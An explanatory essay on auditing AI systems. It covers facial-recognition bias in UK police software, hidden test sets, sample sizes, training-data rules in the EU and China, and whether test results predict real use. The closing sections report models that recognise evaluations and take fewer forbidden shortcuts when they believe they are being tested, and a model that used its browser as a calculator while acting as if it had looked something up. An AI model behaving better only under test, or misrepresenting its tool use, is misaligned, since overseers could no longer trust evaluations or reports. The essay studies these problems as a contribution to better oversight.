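UK police forces search a database of about 19 million custody photographs roughly 25,000 times a month to identify suspects in images from cameras and phones. The Home Office, the interior ministry, asked the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's counterpart to NIST, to test the search software, which is made by the German company Cognitec. The software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

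The false positive rate varied much more by race. It was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, the journalist Tom Quinn reports. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would produce about four false leads if the people were white and about 550 if they were Black.

Cognitec was among the suppliers whose results stood out in NIST's July 2024 round. But the police were using version 5.5 of its product, which had an older algorithm than version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A buyer who relied on the company's reputation in NIST's tests would have learned little about the software the police had.

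The Home Office received draft findings of possible bias in March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, and raised the threshold, the score a photograph needs before the software returns it as a possible match. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the police chiefs reversed the change the following month.

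The public learned of the results in December 2025. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of them only the week before, some 20 months after the draft findings. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing. There are good reasons to keep custody photographs secret, but they don't apply to the error rates, which identify nobody. A government that keeps its test data secret therefore needs a deadline for publishing the results, particularly when it also operates the system.

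The Home Office has chosen a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA. The laboratory found settings at which the algorithm is accurate and shows no significant variation between groups, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). By November 2026 ministers were describing it as "without bias", which goes further than the finding. The result holds only if the police use suitable settings. According to another answer on Parallel Parliament, a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces. Whether a difference is statistically significant also depends on how many people from each group are included in the test.

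In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promised a law that would require independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked how national standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough resources.

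The new algorithm will not be available to forces until 2027. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the current one still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian.

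### A medical archive that hides a fifth of its images

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is an American archive of medical scans, led by three professional bodies for radiologists and medical physicists and hosted by the University of Chicago. After removing patients' identities, it releases about 80% of the images for anyone to use and withholds the other 20% for testing, as *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (2023) explains.

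To keep the two parts similar, MIDRC uses stratified sampling. It sorts patients by characteristics such as age, sex and race, then splits each group in the same proportion. A purely random split could leave small groups over- or underrepresented in the hidden part. If the archive had 50 patients from one group, a random split would put ten of them in the hidden part on average, but could put in five or fifteen.

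A developer can train a program on the open images and then ask MIDRC to test it. MIDRC advises on the test, runs the program on hidden images that suit the program's purpose, and reports to the developer and to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In an example from MIDRC, the program gets an AUC of 0.82. This means that, given one patient with the disease and one without, the program would give the sick patient the higher score 82% of the time.

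This gives researchers plenty of data to study and lets the FDA test a program on images its developer could not have used to train it. But both parts come from the same archive. If one hospital's scanner leaves a mark on its images and that hospital treats the sickest patients, a program could learn to look for the mark and do well on the hidden images too. It would then fail at a hospital with a different scanner. To catch this, MIDRC would have to hide every image that came from certain hospitals, not just a share of each hospital's images.

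### How many people each group needs

A dataset can be very large and still contain too few people from a small group to show that a system treats them worse. The number an auditor needs depends mainly on the size of the gap she wants to detect. Suppose a system makes errors for 5% of one group and 7% of another. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not (5% significance). With groups of equal size, each needs

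*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200 cases.

The first bracket reflects the two probabilities she chose, the second measures how much chance affects the results, and the last is the gap. Because the formula squares the gap, halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases.

| True error rates in the two groups | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | about 140 |
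| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,200 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The last row applies to good face recognition software, which rarely produces false positives. A laboratory that ran 2,000 searches per group would probably find no significant difference even if one group's rate were double the other's. When a government announces that a test found no significant variation, it should also publish the number of searches for each group and the smallest difference the test could reliably have detected.

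The benefits auditor is more likely to detect a gap. With 7,600 honest majority claims and 1,900 honest minority claims, she would have an 88% chance of detecting a difference between wrongful flag rates of 5% and 7%, because the large number of majority claims makes up for the smaller number of minority ones. But if only 190 of the minority claims came from single mothers, and the system wrongly flagged 7% of those, she would have about a 19% chance of detecting the gap between them and the majority.

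Collecting more cases at random is a slow remedy. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, the auditor would need about 220,000 claims to get 2,200 from that group. Instead, she can oversample by deliberately choosing more claims from that group, then correct for this when she calculates overall figures. An archive that hides a fifth of its data, as MIDRC does, needs about 11,000 patients from a group to have 2,200 in the hidden part. A single hospital or city may not have enough people from a rare group, in which case several would have to combine their data.

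### Holding data on race and health

To sample a small group on purpose, someone has to know who belongs to it. EU law forbids organisations from processing data on people's ethnic origin or health unless an exception applies. A supplier can comply by never asking applicants about their ethnic origin, but then it cannot find out whether its system discriminates on that basis.

The original AI Act's exception for checking bias covered only providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Union extended it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The benefits agency can therefore check the system for bias without waiting for its supplier. Lawmakers reasoned that deployers can cause bias too, and that bias also arises outside the high-risk category, for instance in tools that score applications for public permits. The amendment does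 not require these additional checks.

Besides meeting the limits on necessity, access and retention described earlier, an organisation that relies on the exception must restrict re-use of the data, replace names with codes or similar, and record why no other data would do. It must also not share the data with any other party. This protects people whose ethnic origin or illness could be used against them, but makes a shared test dataset difficult to build.

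Suppose five cities use the same benefits system, and each has 450 honest applicants from a small ethnic group. Together they have 2,250, enough to detect a rise in false positives from 5% to 7%. They cannot rely on this exception to send the applicants' ethnic data to a national laboratory. But each city could run the same test on its own records and send the laboratory only the number of honest applicants in each group and the number of those the system flagged. The laboratory would add up the counts, but it would have to trust each city's figures or send someone to watch the test. Very small counts could still identify people.

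It is less clear how the condition fits with a market surveillance authority's separate power to demand test data. Guidance would help, because an official who can see only the totals cannot check whether a city put applicants in the right groups.

### Public, hidden, part-hidden or renewed?

| Design | Who can repeat the test | Protection against training on it | What outsiders have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
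| Public, such as AdvBench | Anyone | None once it is published | Little, since they can read every question |
| Hidden, such as NIST's face tests | The keeper | Strong if the keeper limits submissions and prevents leaks | The choice of data and the answer key |
| Part-hidden, such as MIDRC | Anyone for the open part, the keeper for the rest | Strong for the hidden part | That the hidden part resembles the open part |
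| Renewed, with old questions published | Anyone for past rounds | Strong while each round is new | The current round, until the keeper publishes it |

A public dataset is best for developing test methods, because other people can find its mistakes. It is a poor basis for deciding whether a company may sell a product, because the company has a strong incentive to train on it. Hidden data are better for that decision, and the evaluation tools the EU's AI Office has commissioned will use them.

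A partly hidden test can reveal contamination as well as prevent it. Suppose the keeper writes 800 questions, publishes a random half and hides the rest. If a model later gets 90% of the public questions right but only 75% of the hidden ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the model was probably trained on the public questions. MIDRC's split does not allow this check, because developers are supposed to train on its open images.

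Renewing the test set limits the damage from leaks and lets outsiders inspect old sets, but it makes scores hard to compare over time. If a model scores 80% this year after its predecessor scored 85%, the new questions may simply be harder. The keeper can check by running a model trained before either set existed on both sets. If that model does equally well on both, the sets are about equally hard.

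The keeper of a hidden test can also give outsiders reasons to trust the test without revealing the questions. It can publish how many cases come from each group, who marked the answers and how often the markers disagreed. It can publish a fingerprint of the dataset before testing starts, so that nobody can later swap the questions unnoticed. It can also let a few independent experts inspect the data in confidence.

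For the benefits system, the most convincing arrangement would be to keep the test claims hidden and replace them every year. The agency could not publish the claims even after use, because they contain personal details, but it could publish the error rates for each group. Investigating new claims every year would be expensive. If each investigation takes two hours, 10,000 claims would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for twelve officers.

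## Should states curate or inspect training data?

A hidden test can reveal that a system treats one group worse than another, but by then the developer has trained it and an agency may have bought it. States can also act earlier, on the training data. They can curate data by building or funding datasets that developers are free to use or ignore. They can also inspect data by setting rules for what developers gather themselves and checking compliance. Inspection reaches every developer the law covers, but officials then have to judge data they did not choose and often cannot see.

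### Public datasets

Developers train chatbots largely on text from the web, which has plenty of English and very little Romansh, a Swiss language with tens of thousands of speakers. Companies would earn little by changing that. A government could build a shared dataset from the laws, parliamentary debates and public archives it already holds. It can also negotiate with publishers once on everybody's behalf and record where each text came from. Inspectors could then examine the dataset once instead of separately at every company that uses it.

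India's government opened AIKosh, a public platform for datasets and models, in March 2025. It started with more than 300 datasets and now has several thousand. Each dataset has its own terms, so a developer has to check them one by one.

The EU helped fund HPLT, a project that extracts text from web archives. Its third release contains about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages. Anyone may use the collection, but the project's licence covers only the packaging, because the project does not own the text. Europarl, a far smaller collection, pairs sentences from the European Parliament's debates with their translations and covers 21 languages. Its compilers know of no copyright restrictions on it.

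The HPLT licence exposes a weakness in the argument that public datasets are lawful. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) warns that a dataset anyone can download for free may still contain text whose owners forbid training on it. A state that only repackages web text passes this problem on to developers. It can avoid the problem by using only its own documents, but the resulting model would be trained heavily on official text such as speeches.

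### What outsiders can check in an open model

Switzerland has built a model on open data. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the data was in languages other than English. Most of the data came from existing open collections of web pages, which the team filtered. The team added Europarl's translations in the last stage of training.

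A new version followed in July 2026. According to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026), anyone may use the model, even commercially, and the canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents.

The team published the programs that rebuild its training data. Suppose a Romansh novelist wants to know what happened to her work.

A writer can check whether her book was included by searching the rebuilt training data for sentences from it. In practice she would need a university's help, because the raw material runs to hundreds of terabytes. The search would also miss a translation of the book.

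**Did the team respect her opt-out?** Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. In January 2025 the Apertus team set out to collect these files from the million English-language sites and the million other sites that contributed the most text. It then deleted every page that the files blocked, going back to 2013, which removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. The novelist can compare an archived copy of her site's file with the data. She can also see the policy's limits. The team treated a site with no available file as having agreed, and it never checked sites outside the two lists, which may well include hers.

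When training data is open, a tester can search it for leaked test questions before relying on a model's score, which she cannot do with a closed model.

All three checks assume that the team really trained the model on the data its programs produce. Searching the data cannot confirm that.

Openness also reveals faults that a closed developer could keep quiet about. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained filters for toxic text in only nine languages, and outside the 20 languages with the most data, they used the web text much as they found it. Speakers of small languages therefore get a model trained on more text in their language than most models are, but nobody has cleaned that text as carefully as the English.

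Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Regulators therefore cannot use its openness to learn about the data behind the chatbots most people use. They need rules that bind the developers of those chatbots to learn about that data.

### China's samples and pass rates

China has set numerical rules of this kind. The current version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their registration.

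Before collecting any data, the company checks a random sample from the source, which may be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. It checks another sample after collection. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not use the source. That phrase covers 29 kinds of content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination and breaches of copyright. The company then filters all the data it has kept, and an assessor checks the filtered data and the finished model.

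| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
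| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The questions used to test the model's answers come from a bank of at least 2,000, which the assessor has to update every month. The bank covers 31 risks: the 29 kinds of content, plus inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. It includes at least 50 questions for each political or discriminatory risk and at least 20 for each of the others.

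A sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure the overall share of bad items well, but it can easily miss rare content. If 5% of the items were bad, the data would meet the 96% mark only about once in 500 checks. If one item in 100,000 explained how to make a nerve agent, the sample would contain no such item 96% of the time. An assessor who did find one could still pass the data, since the mark allows 160 bad items.

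The pass marks also pool very different harms. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 are about ethnic hatred, a model could fail all 50 and still have failed only 2.5% of the total, well within the 10% allowed. A regulator who wanted to prevent this would need a separate pass mark for each risk.

The standard also risks contaminating the test, because it suggests that companies use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then retest it, possibly on the same questions.

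Some less prominent checks cover where the data came from. An assessor examines the licences of at least a tenth of the open datasets a company used. The assessor also samples 1,000 items from the data the company collected itself, looks for records of when and where the company got them, and checks 100 of those items for content whose owners had forbidden collection. One such item is enough to fail the check. But if 1% of the company's data broke the rule, a sample of 100 would miss it 37% of the time.

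Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which are subject to the standard, were among the organisations that drafted it. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely. The standard's pass marks don't show how often assessors fail anyone in practice.

### The EU's public summary

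The EU requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data on a common template, but it does not set a minimum standard for the data itself. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

| Source of data | What the provider has to disclose | What it can leave out |
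|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of large ones, meaning over 3% of the public data of that type | Names of smaller ones |
| Websites it crawled | Names of its crawlers, dates, and the top 10% of sites by amount of content | The other 90% of sites; individual pages and works |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which types of content | Who granted them |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known | Names, if not |
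| Its own users | Which of its services the data came from | Further details |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it | The data themselves |

Smaller companies list the top 5% of sites or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. The provider also describes how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. It gives the total amount of data only in broad ranges, so a provider that trained a model on 11 trillion tokens of text ticks the same box as one that used 100 trillion.

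The novelist would probably not learn from the summary whether a provider used her book. Suppose the book is on a library's website. If the summary lists the site, she knows that the provider took something from it, but not whether it took her book. If the site is missing, it may be among the 90% that the provider need not name. The provider could also have got the book from somebody else's crawl or a private dataset. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell people on request whether they used content from a particular site.

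The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not check whether a given work was in the data. A copyright holder who sues has to prove that it was, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out.

Published summaries often contain less than the template asks for. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Where the template calls for a list of sites, OpenAI describes kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources". Asked whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI ticked a box marked "other", which the template does not have, instead of "yes" or "no". Providers are supposed to publish the summary by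 the day a model is released, but OpenAI's is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model went on sale and three days before the AI Office could start enforcing the rule.

OpenAI is not unusual. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) devised 242 checks for grading summaries. In January 2026 they could find only four summaries, none from a leading developer, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. By early August there were 39, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab, where two of the three researchers work, found no provider that named the sites it had crawled. Most also did not say which version of Common Crawl they had used, so nobody can look up which pages that version contained.

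The AI Accountability Lab has since found 80 training data summaries and lists another 46 models that appear to lack one. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and GPT-5.2 a C+ and a D+. These grades measure how fully and clearly a provider has filled in the form. Bria, an image company that says it trains only on licensed data, also scored highly, partly because the form asks so little about such data. Outsiders can't use the form to check whether Bria's claim is true.

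In August 2026 the European Commission used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading AI developers on subjects including copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The developers' answers go to the Commission and may never reach the novelist.

### Proving what a model learned from

Without the developer's help, an outsider can only investigate the training data by questioning the model. If a chatbot recites a page of a novel, it was probably trained on that page, though perhaps in a review that quoted it. If it cannot, the outsider has learned very little, because a model may be unable to recite text it was trained on. The Apertus team put passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times, but left out about 2% of the tokens when correcting the model's predictions, so that it was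 never trained to predict a passage in full. The model did not recite the passages even after 128 exposures.

Stronger evidence has to come from the developer's own records. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way of using them in 2023, which they called proof of training data. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer records the data in the order the model saw them, the training program and its settings, and saves a copy of the model at regular intervals.
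2. It commits to these records by handing over fingerprints of them, so that it cannot rewrite them later.
3. A verifier picks some of the intervals. For each, she takes the saved copy from the start, trains it on the recorded data and compares the result with the next saved copy.
4. She also tests whether each saved copy does unusually well on the data it is supposed to have just seen. Models briefly overfit to recent examples, so data that the developer listed but never used would not show this effect.

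The developer also has to show that training started from random numbers. Otherwise the developer could begin with a model already trained on pirated books and keep accurate records from then on.

Suppose the records are divided into 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 50 of them, which takes about 5% of the original computing. She has a 93% chance of catching at least one false interval if the developer lied about the data in 50 of them, but only a 5% chance if it lied about one. For a model the size of Apertus, one interval would contain 15 billion tokens, about as much text as 100,000 novels.

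Smaller additions are even harder to catch. Two runs of the same training program can differ slightly because of how chips round numbers, so the verifier has to accept a near match. A developer could add a few hundred documents undetected if their effect is smaller than that margin. This would matter little to a regulator checking whether a model learned mostly from licensed text, but a great deal to one looking for planted documents that create a backdoor, and to the novelist, whose book is a single document.

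Proof of which data a model was trained on cannot show that the developer had the right to use them. It also cannot trace the data to sources missing from the developer's records. If another model generated a thousand summaries of a novel and the developer trained on those, the records would accurately list the summaries but not the novel. The EU template is meant to close this gap by having developers report which models generated their synthetic data, but for a model on the market they need to give only its name and a link to its own training data summary.

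The verifier also has to see the data and the model, which few developers would allow. She could work inside secure hardware, or the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs, though the proofs are still far too slow for training runs of this size. Apertus is the easiest large model to try this on because its team has published its code, data-preparation programs and intermediate copies of the model, while the developers with the most to hide publish none of these.

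### Behaviour, opinions and secrets

Critics of both approaches object that good data do not guarantee a good model. Apertus supports their objection. Its developers removed the 5% of documents that scored worst for toxicity in each of nine languages, but they still warn that the model may produce toxic text and should not be used without further testing. China's standard includes a separate test of the model's answers, which suggests that inspecting the data is not enough.

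Checks on data are still worth having, because some duties concern the data themselves. A developer that trains on someone's medical records without permission wrongs that person even if the model never repeats them. Data can also explain a fault that a test has found, as the label "irregular" did in the benefits example. But a content filter would have passed those claims, which contained nothing illegal, and a list of datasets would have described them only as "five years of old claims". Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that current transparency laws do not reveal such problems, because they cover what a dataset contains but leave the practices and reasoning behind it hidden. China's standard goes further by requiring written labelling rules and a review of the work by a second person. Even that might not have helped in the benefits example, because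 the staff were correctly following a bad rule.

The fear that official data will impose official opinions is well founded in China. Companies must exclude, among other things, any content "harming the national image". Their models also cannot avoid such subjects, because they have to give acceptable answers to questions on topics such as China's political system and its heroic martyrs.

A public dataset that developers are free to ignore is much less of a threat than a filter that every company must apply, but it can still bias a model, for instance if it contains many ministers' speeches and little from their critics. A state can reduce this risk by taking texts from many independent institutions and publishing its filters, so that people can see what it removed. Apertus's developers published their toxicity filters and the charter they used for answers on controversial subjects. Inspectors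 could confine themselves to content that a court has found or would find illegal, which is a narrower category than "unhealthy" content.

Developers object most strongly to disclosure, because their choice and mixture of data are things competitors would especially want to copy. The European Commission designed its disclosure template to keep the exact mixture secret. Full publication would also harm people whose private information is in the data. The Apertus team's privacy filter removes details such as email addresses and bank account numbers, but it could leave a name next to an illness in an old forum post.

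However, the novelist only needs an answer about one book, not a view of the whole mixture. A developer could keep a searchable index of its training data, let rightsholders submit passages, and tell them only whether it found a match. It would have to limit the number of requests, because a competitor could learn something about the mixture by submitting millions of passages. Inspectors could search the data themselves for a few hundred of the works people had asked about and compare the results with the developer's replies. They would still have to trust that the index was complete, unless the developer had committed to its records before training began.

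## Do test results predict how a system behaves in use?

Even with deep access and hidden questions, a tester learns only how a system behaved in the cases and conditions she chose. A system can pass and still break the law or harm people, because the score may not measure what the law requires and people may use the system in ways the test did not cover. The company may also behave differently when it knows that someone is testing, and the model may do so when it detects a test.

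### When the score and the law disagree

A test is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. The 80% rule for hiring shows how a fairness score can fail to do this. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) uses the rule as a pass mark, so a system complies if the ratio of selection rates between groups is at least 80%. The American guidelines that introduced the rule in 1978 left more to judgement. A smaller gap could still count against an employer if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if the numbers were small. An employer could also defend a real gap by showing that its selection method was related to the job.

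Suppose a large employer's software accepts 1,000 of 2,000 men and 840 of 2,000 women. The women's acceptance rate is 84% of the men's, which passes, although chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a million. A small firm's software accepts five of ten men and three of ten women. Its ratio is 60%, which fails, although chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 65% of the time. A lawyer would worry much more about the large employer.

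Checking whether a score is valid requires comparing it with the outcome it stands for. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends naming the score, an independent outcome and the conditions held fixed, then checking whether the score and the outcome change together. The benefits agency could do this with several versions of its screening system. If the versions with the smallest gap in false positives on the test also led to the smallest gap in rent arrears among honest applicants, the test would be a good guide to that harm.

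In the EU, harmonised standards should connect the score to the law. The Commission asks the standards bodies to turn a general requirement of the AI Act, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, into specific measurements and procedures. If it accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and suppliers that follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A standard could require the benefits supplier to report false positive rates for each group and to include enough people from small groups. But the presumption covers only the AI Act's requirements. The agency could still lose a discrimination case even if the supplier followed the standard, because the courts, not a standards committee, decide how large a gap between groups equality law allows.

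The United States relies on voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft from January 2026, NIST AI 800-2, on testing language models with automated question sets. The draft covers choosing a benchmark to suit the objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Evaluators who follow it must decide what they want to know before they pick a test, which gives some protection against measuring the wrong thing. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and considers them most useful when time, expertise or money is short.

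NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a second draft released for comment in August, sets out a four-stage method for designing assessments of a system's real-world impact. NIST is also trying to turn drafts into standards more quickly. According to ANSI (2026), the body that coordinates American standards, NIST gathers views on a topic, writes a "zero draft", revises it after comments and offers it to a standards organisation. The first zero draft, on documenting datasets and models, appeared in July. Standards organisations still have to agree on a text after that, and the EU's standards fell behind at this stage.

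### The gap between tests and use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. It gives three causes. First, many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Second, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. Third, nobody can foresee every way a system with so many uses might fail.

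In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. A company could therefore make its chatbot friendlier in an update, and a regulator who reran the same benchmark would miss the drop in reliability. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

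Tiedrich (2026) argues in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* that governments with very different approaches to regulation increasingly agree that they must close this gap. Tiedrich was a senior adviser on the international report, so the two sources are not independent.

A different mix of users can be enough to produce the gap. Suppose the benefits system wrongly flags 4% of honest applicants who have stayed at one address and 30% of those who have moved twice in a year. In the city where the auditor tests it, 5% of honest applicants have moved twice, so the system wrongly flags 5.3% of honest applicants overall. In a second city with more short-term lets, 20% have moved twice, and the same software wrongly flags 9.2%.

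Auditors may also test a different product from the one people use. They often send questions through an API, a connection for other programs, while consumers use a website or an app. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping recommendations, found that the API and consumer versions differed in whether they displayed sources, which sites appeared and what kinds of source they combined, so results from the API applied only to the API.

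#### OpenAI's forecasts and what happened next

The most direct comparison of test results with behaviour in use is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted unwanted behaviour in these replies in 20 categories, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use, and compared the counts with those from real traffic after the newer model's release. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real counts, but analysed three earlier models in hindsight. The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations across the four releases.

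Williams and colleagues first looked at behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test uses a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, barely better than chance. Those categories covered only forbidden content, but this is still a poor result for a kind of test that developers rely on when deciding whether to release a model.

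The simulation did less well against the assumption that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, its forecast was better in only 11 of the 20 categories and no better overall, mainly because many rates had hardly changed. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was better in eight of 11 categories.

The simulation's worst error was in predicting how often models would use their web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had looked something up. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which are hardest to remove when a model can use tools, edit files or call other services.

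They also found that rates often varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's hidden instructions may explain part of this. An auditor who certified a model and never tested it again would miss such changes.

A state tester could use the same method without OpenAI's private records, though less accurately. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for forecasts based on recent private data. A tester using WildChat would have correctly identified which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. Regulators who could demand recent conversations would get better forecasts, but they would also hold very private material.

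### When a company treats the auditor differently

These comparisons assume that a company gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else, which may not be true. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of adverts, which regulators search for scams. According to Reuters, Meta avoided stricter rules by removing from the library what Japanese regulators were likely to find, instead of checking advertisers systematically.

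Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that an auditor cannot detect whether a company is treating her differently from its customers if all her evidence comes through a channel the company controls. Asking more questions does not help, because the answers can be consistent with each other and still differ from what customers get. She needs a second source of evidence that the company cannot influence.

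The second source can be imperfect. Suppose 200 applicants give the auditor their decision letters from the benefits agency, and she compares them with the answers the supplier's test connection gives for the same people. She can't always match a letter to the right record, so about ten pairs (5%) will disagree even if the supplier is honest. If the supplier gives her special answers for 15% of applicants, about 37 pairs will disagree, far more than bad matching would explain. In a trial on a standard census dataset, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues had a 70% chance of detecting manipulation with 127 such checks.

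The auditor must work out the expected 5% from independent evidence, because a supplier that provided the figure could overstate it and hide the special answers among the supposed errors. The letters, screenshots and browser records that outside investigators collect are therefore useful even to an authority with legal powers of access, which can check the supplier's information against them.

Other researchers try to make special treatment harder. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) left open whether any practical method could do this. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposed that the auditor work out beforehand which answers an honest system could plausibly give, so that implausible ones would stand out. Godinot and colleagues have the company answer a much larger set of questions without knowing which ones the auditor will count. A dishonest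 company would have to falsify many more answers to change the result, and the auditor would be more likely to catch one. This method takes little computing power, but the company has to take part, so in practice a regulator would need the power to require it.

An authority should determine separately whether a system is unfair and whether the company misled the auditor about it, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend. Deception should carry its own penalty, because otherwise a company that expects to fail the audit loses nothing by trying to mislead the auditor.

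### Models that recognise tests

A model can react to being tested even if its developer is honest. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the abstract of the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), many of the properties that oversight of AI agents depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

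Most tests are easy for models to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, it classed 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions were often enough for it to identify a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

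If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results can differ greatly from its behaviour in use. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 30% of tasks it believes are real but only 5% of tasks it believes are tests. It recognises 95% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. Testers would measure a rate of about 6%, when the rate in real use is about 29%. Running more tests would not correct this error, and the 3/*n* rule would be falsely reassuring.

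The evidence on real models is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on a single artificial task, which its author calls very tentative. The author added one line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the share of runs in which it took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

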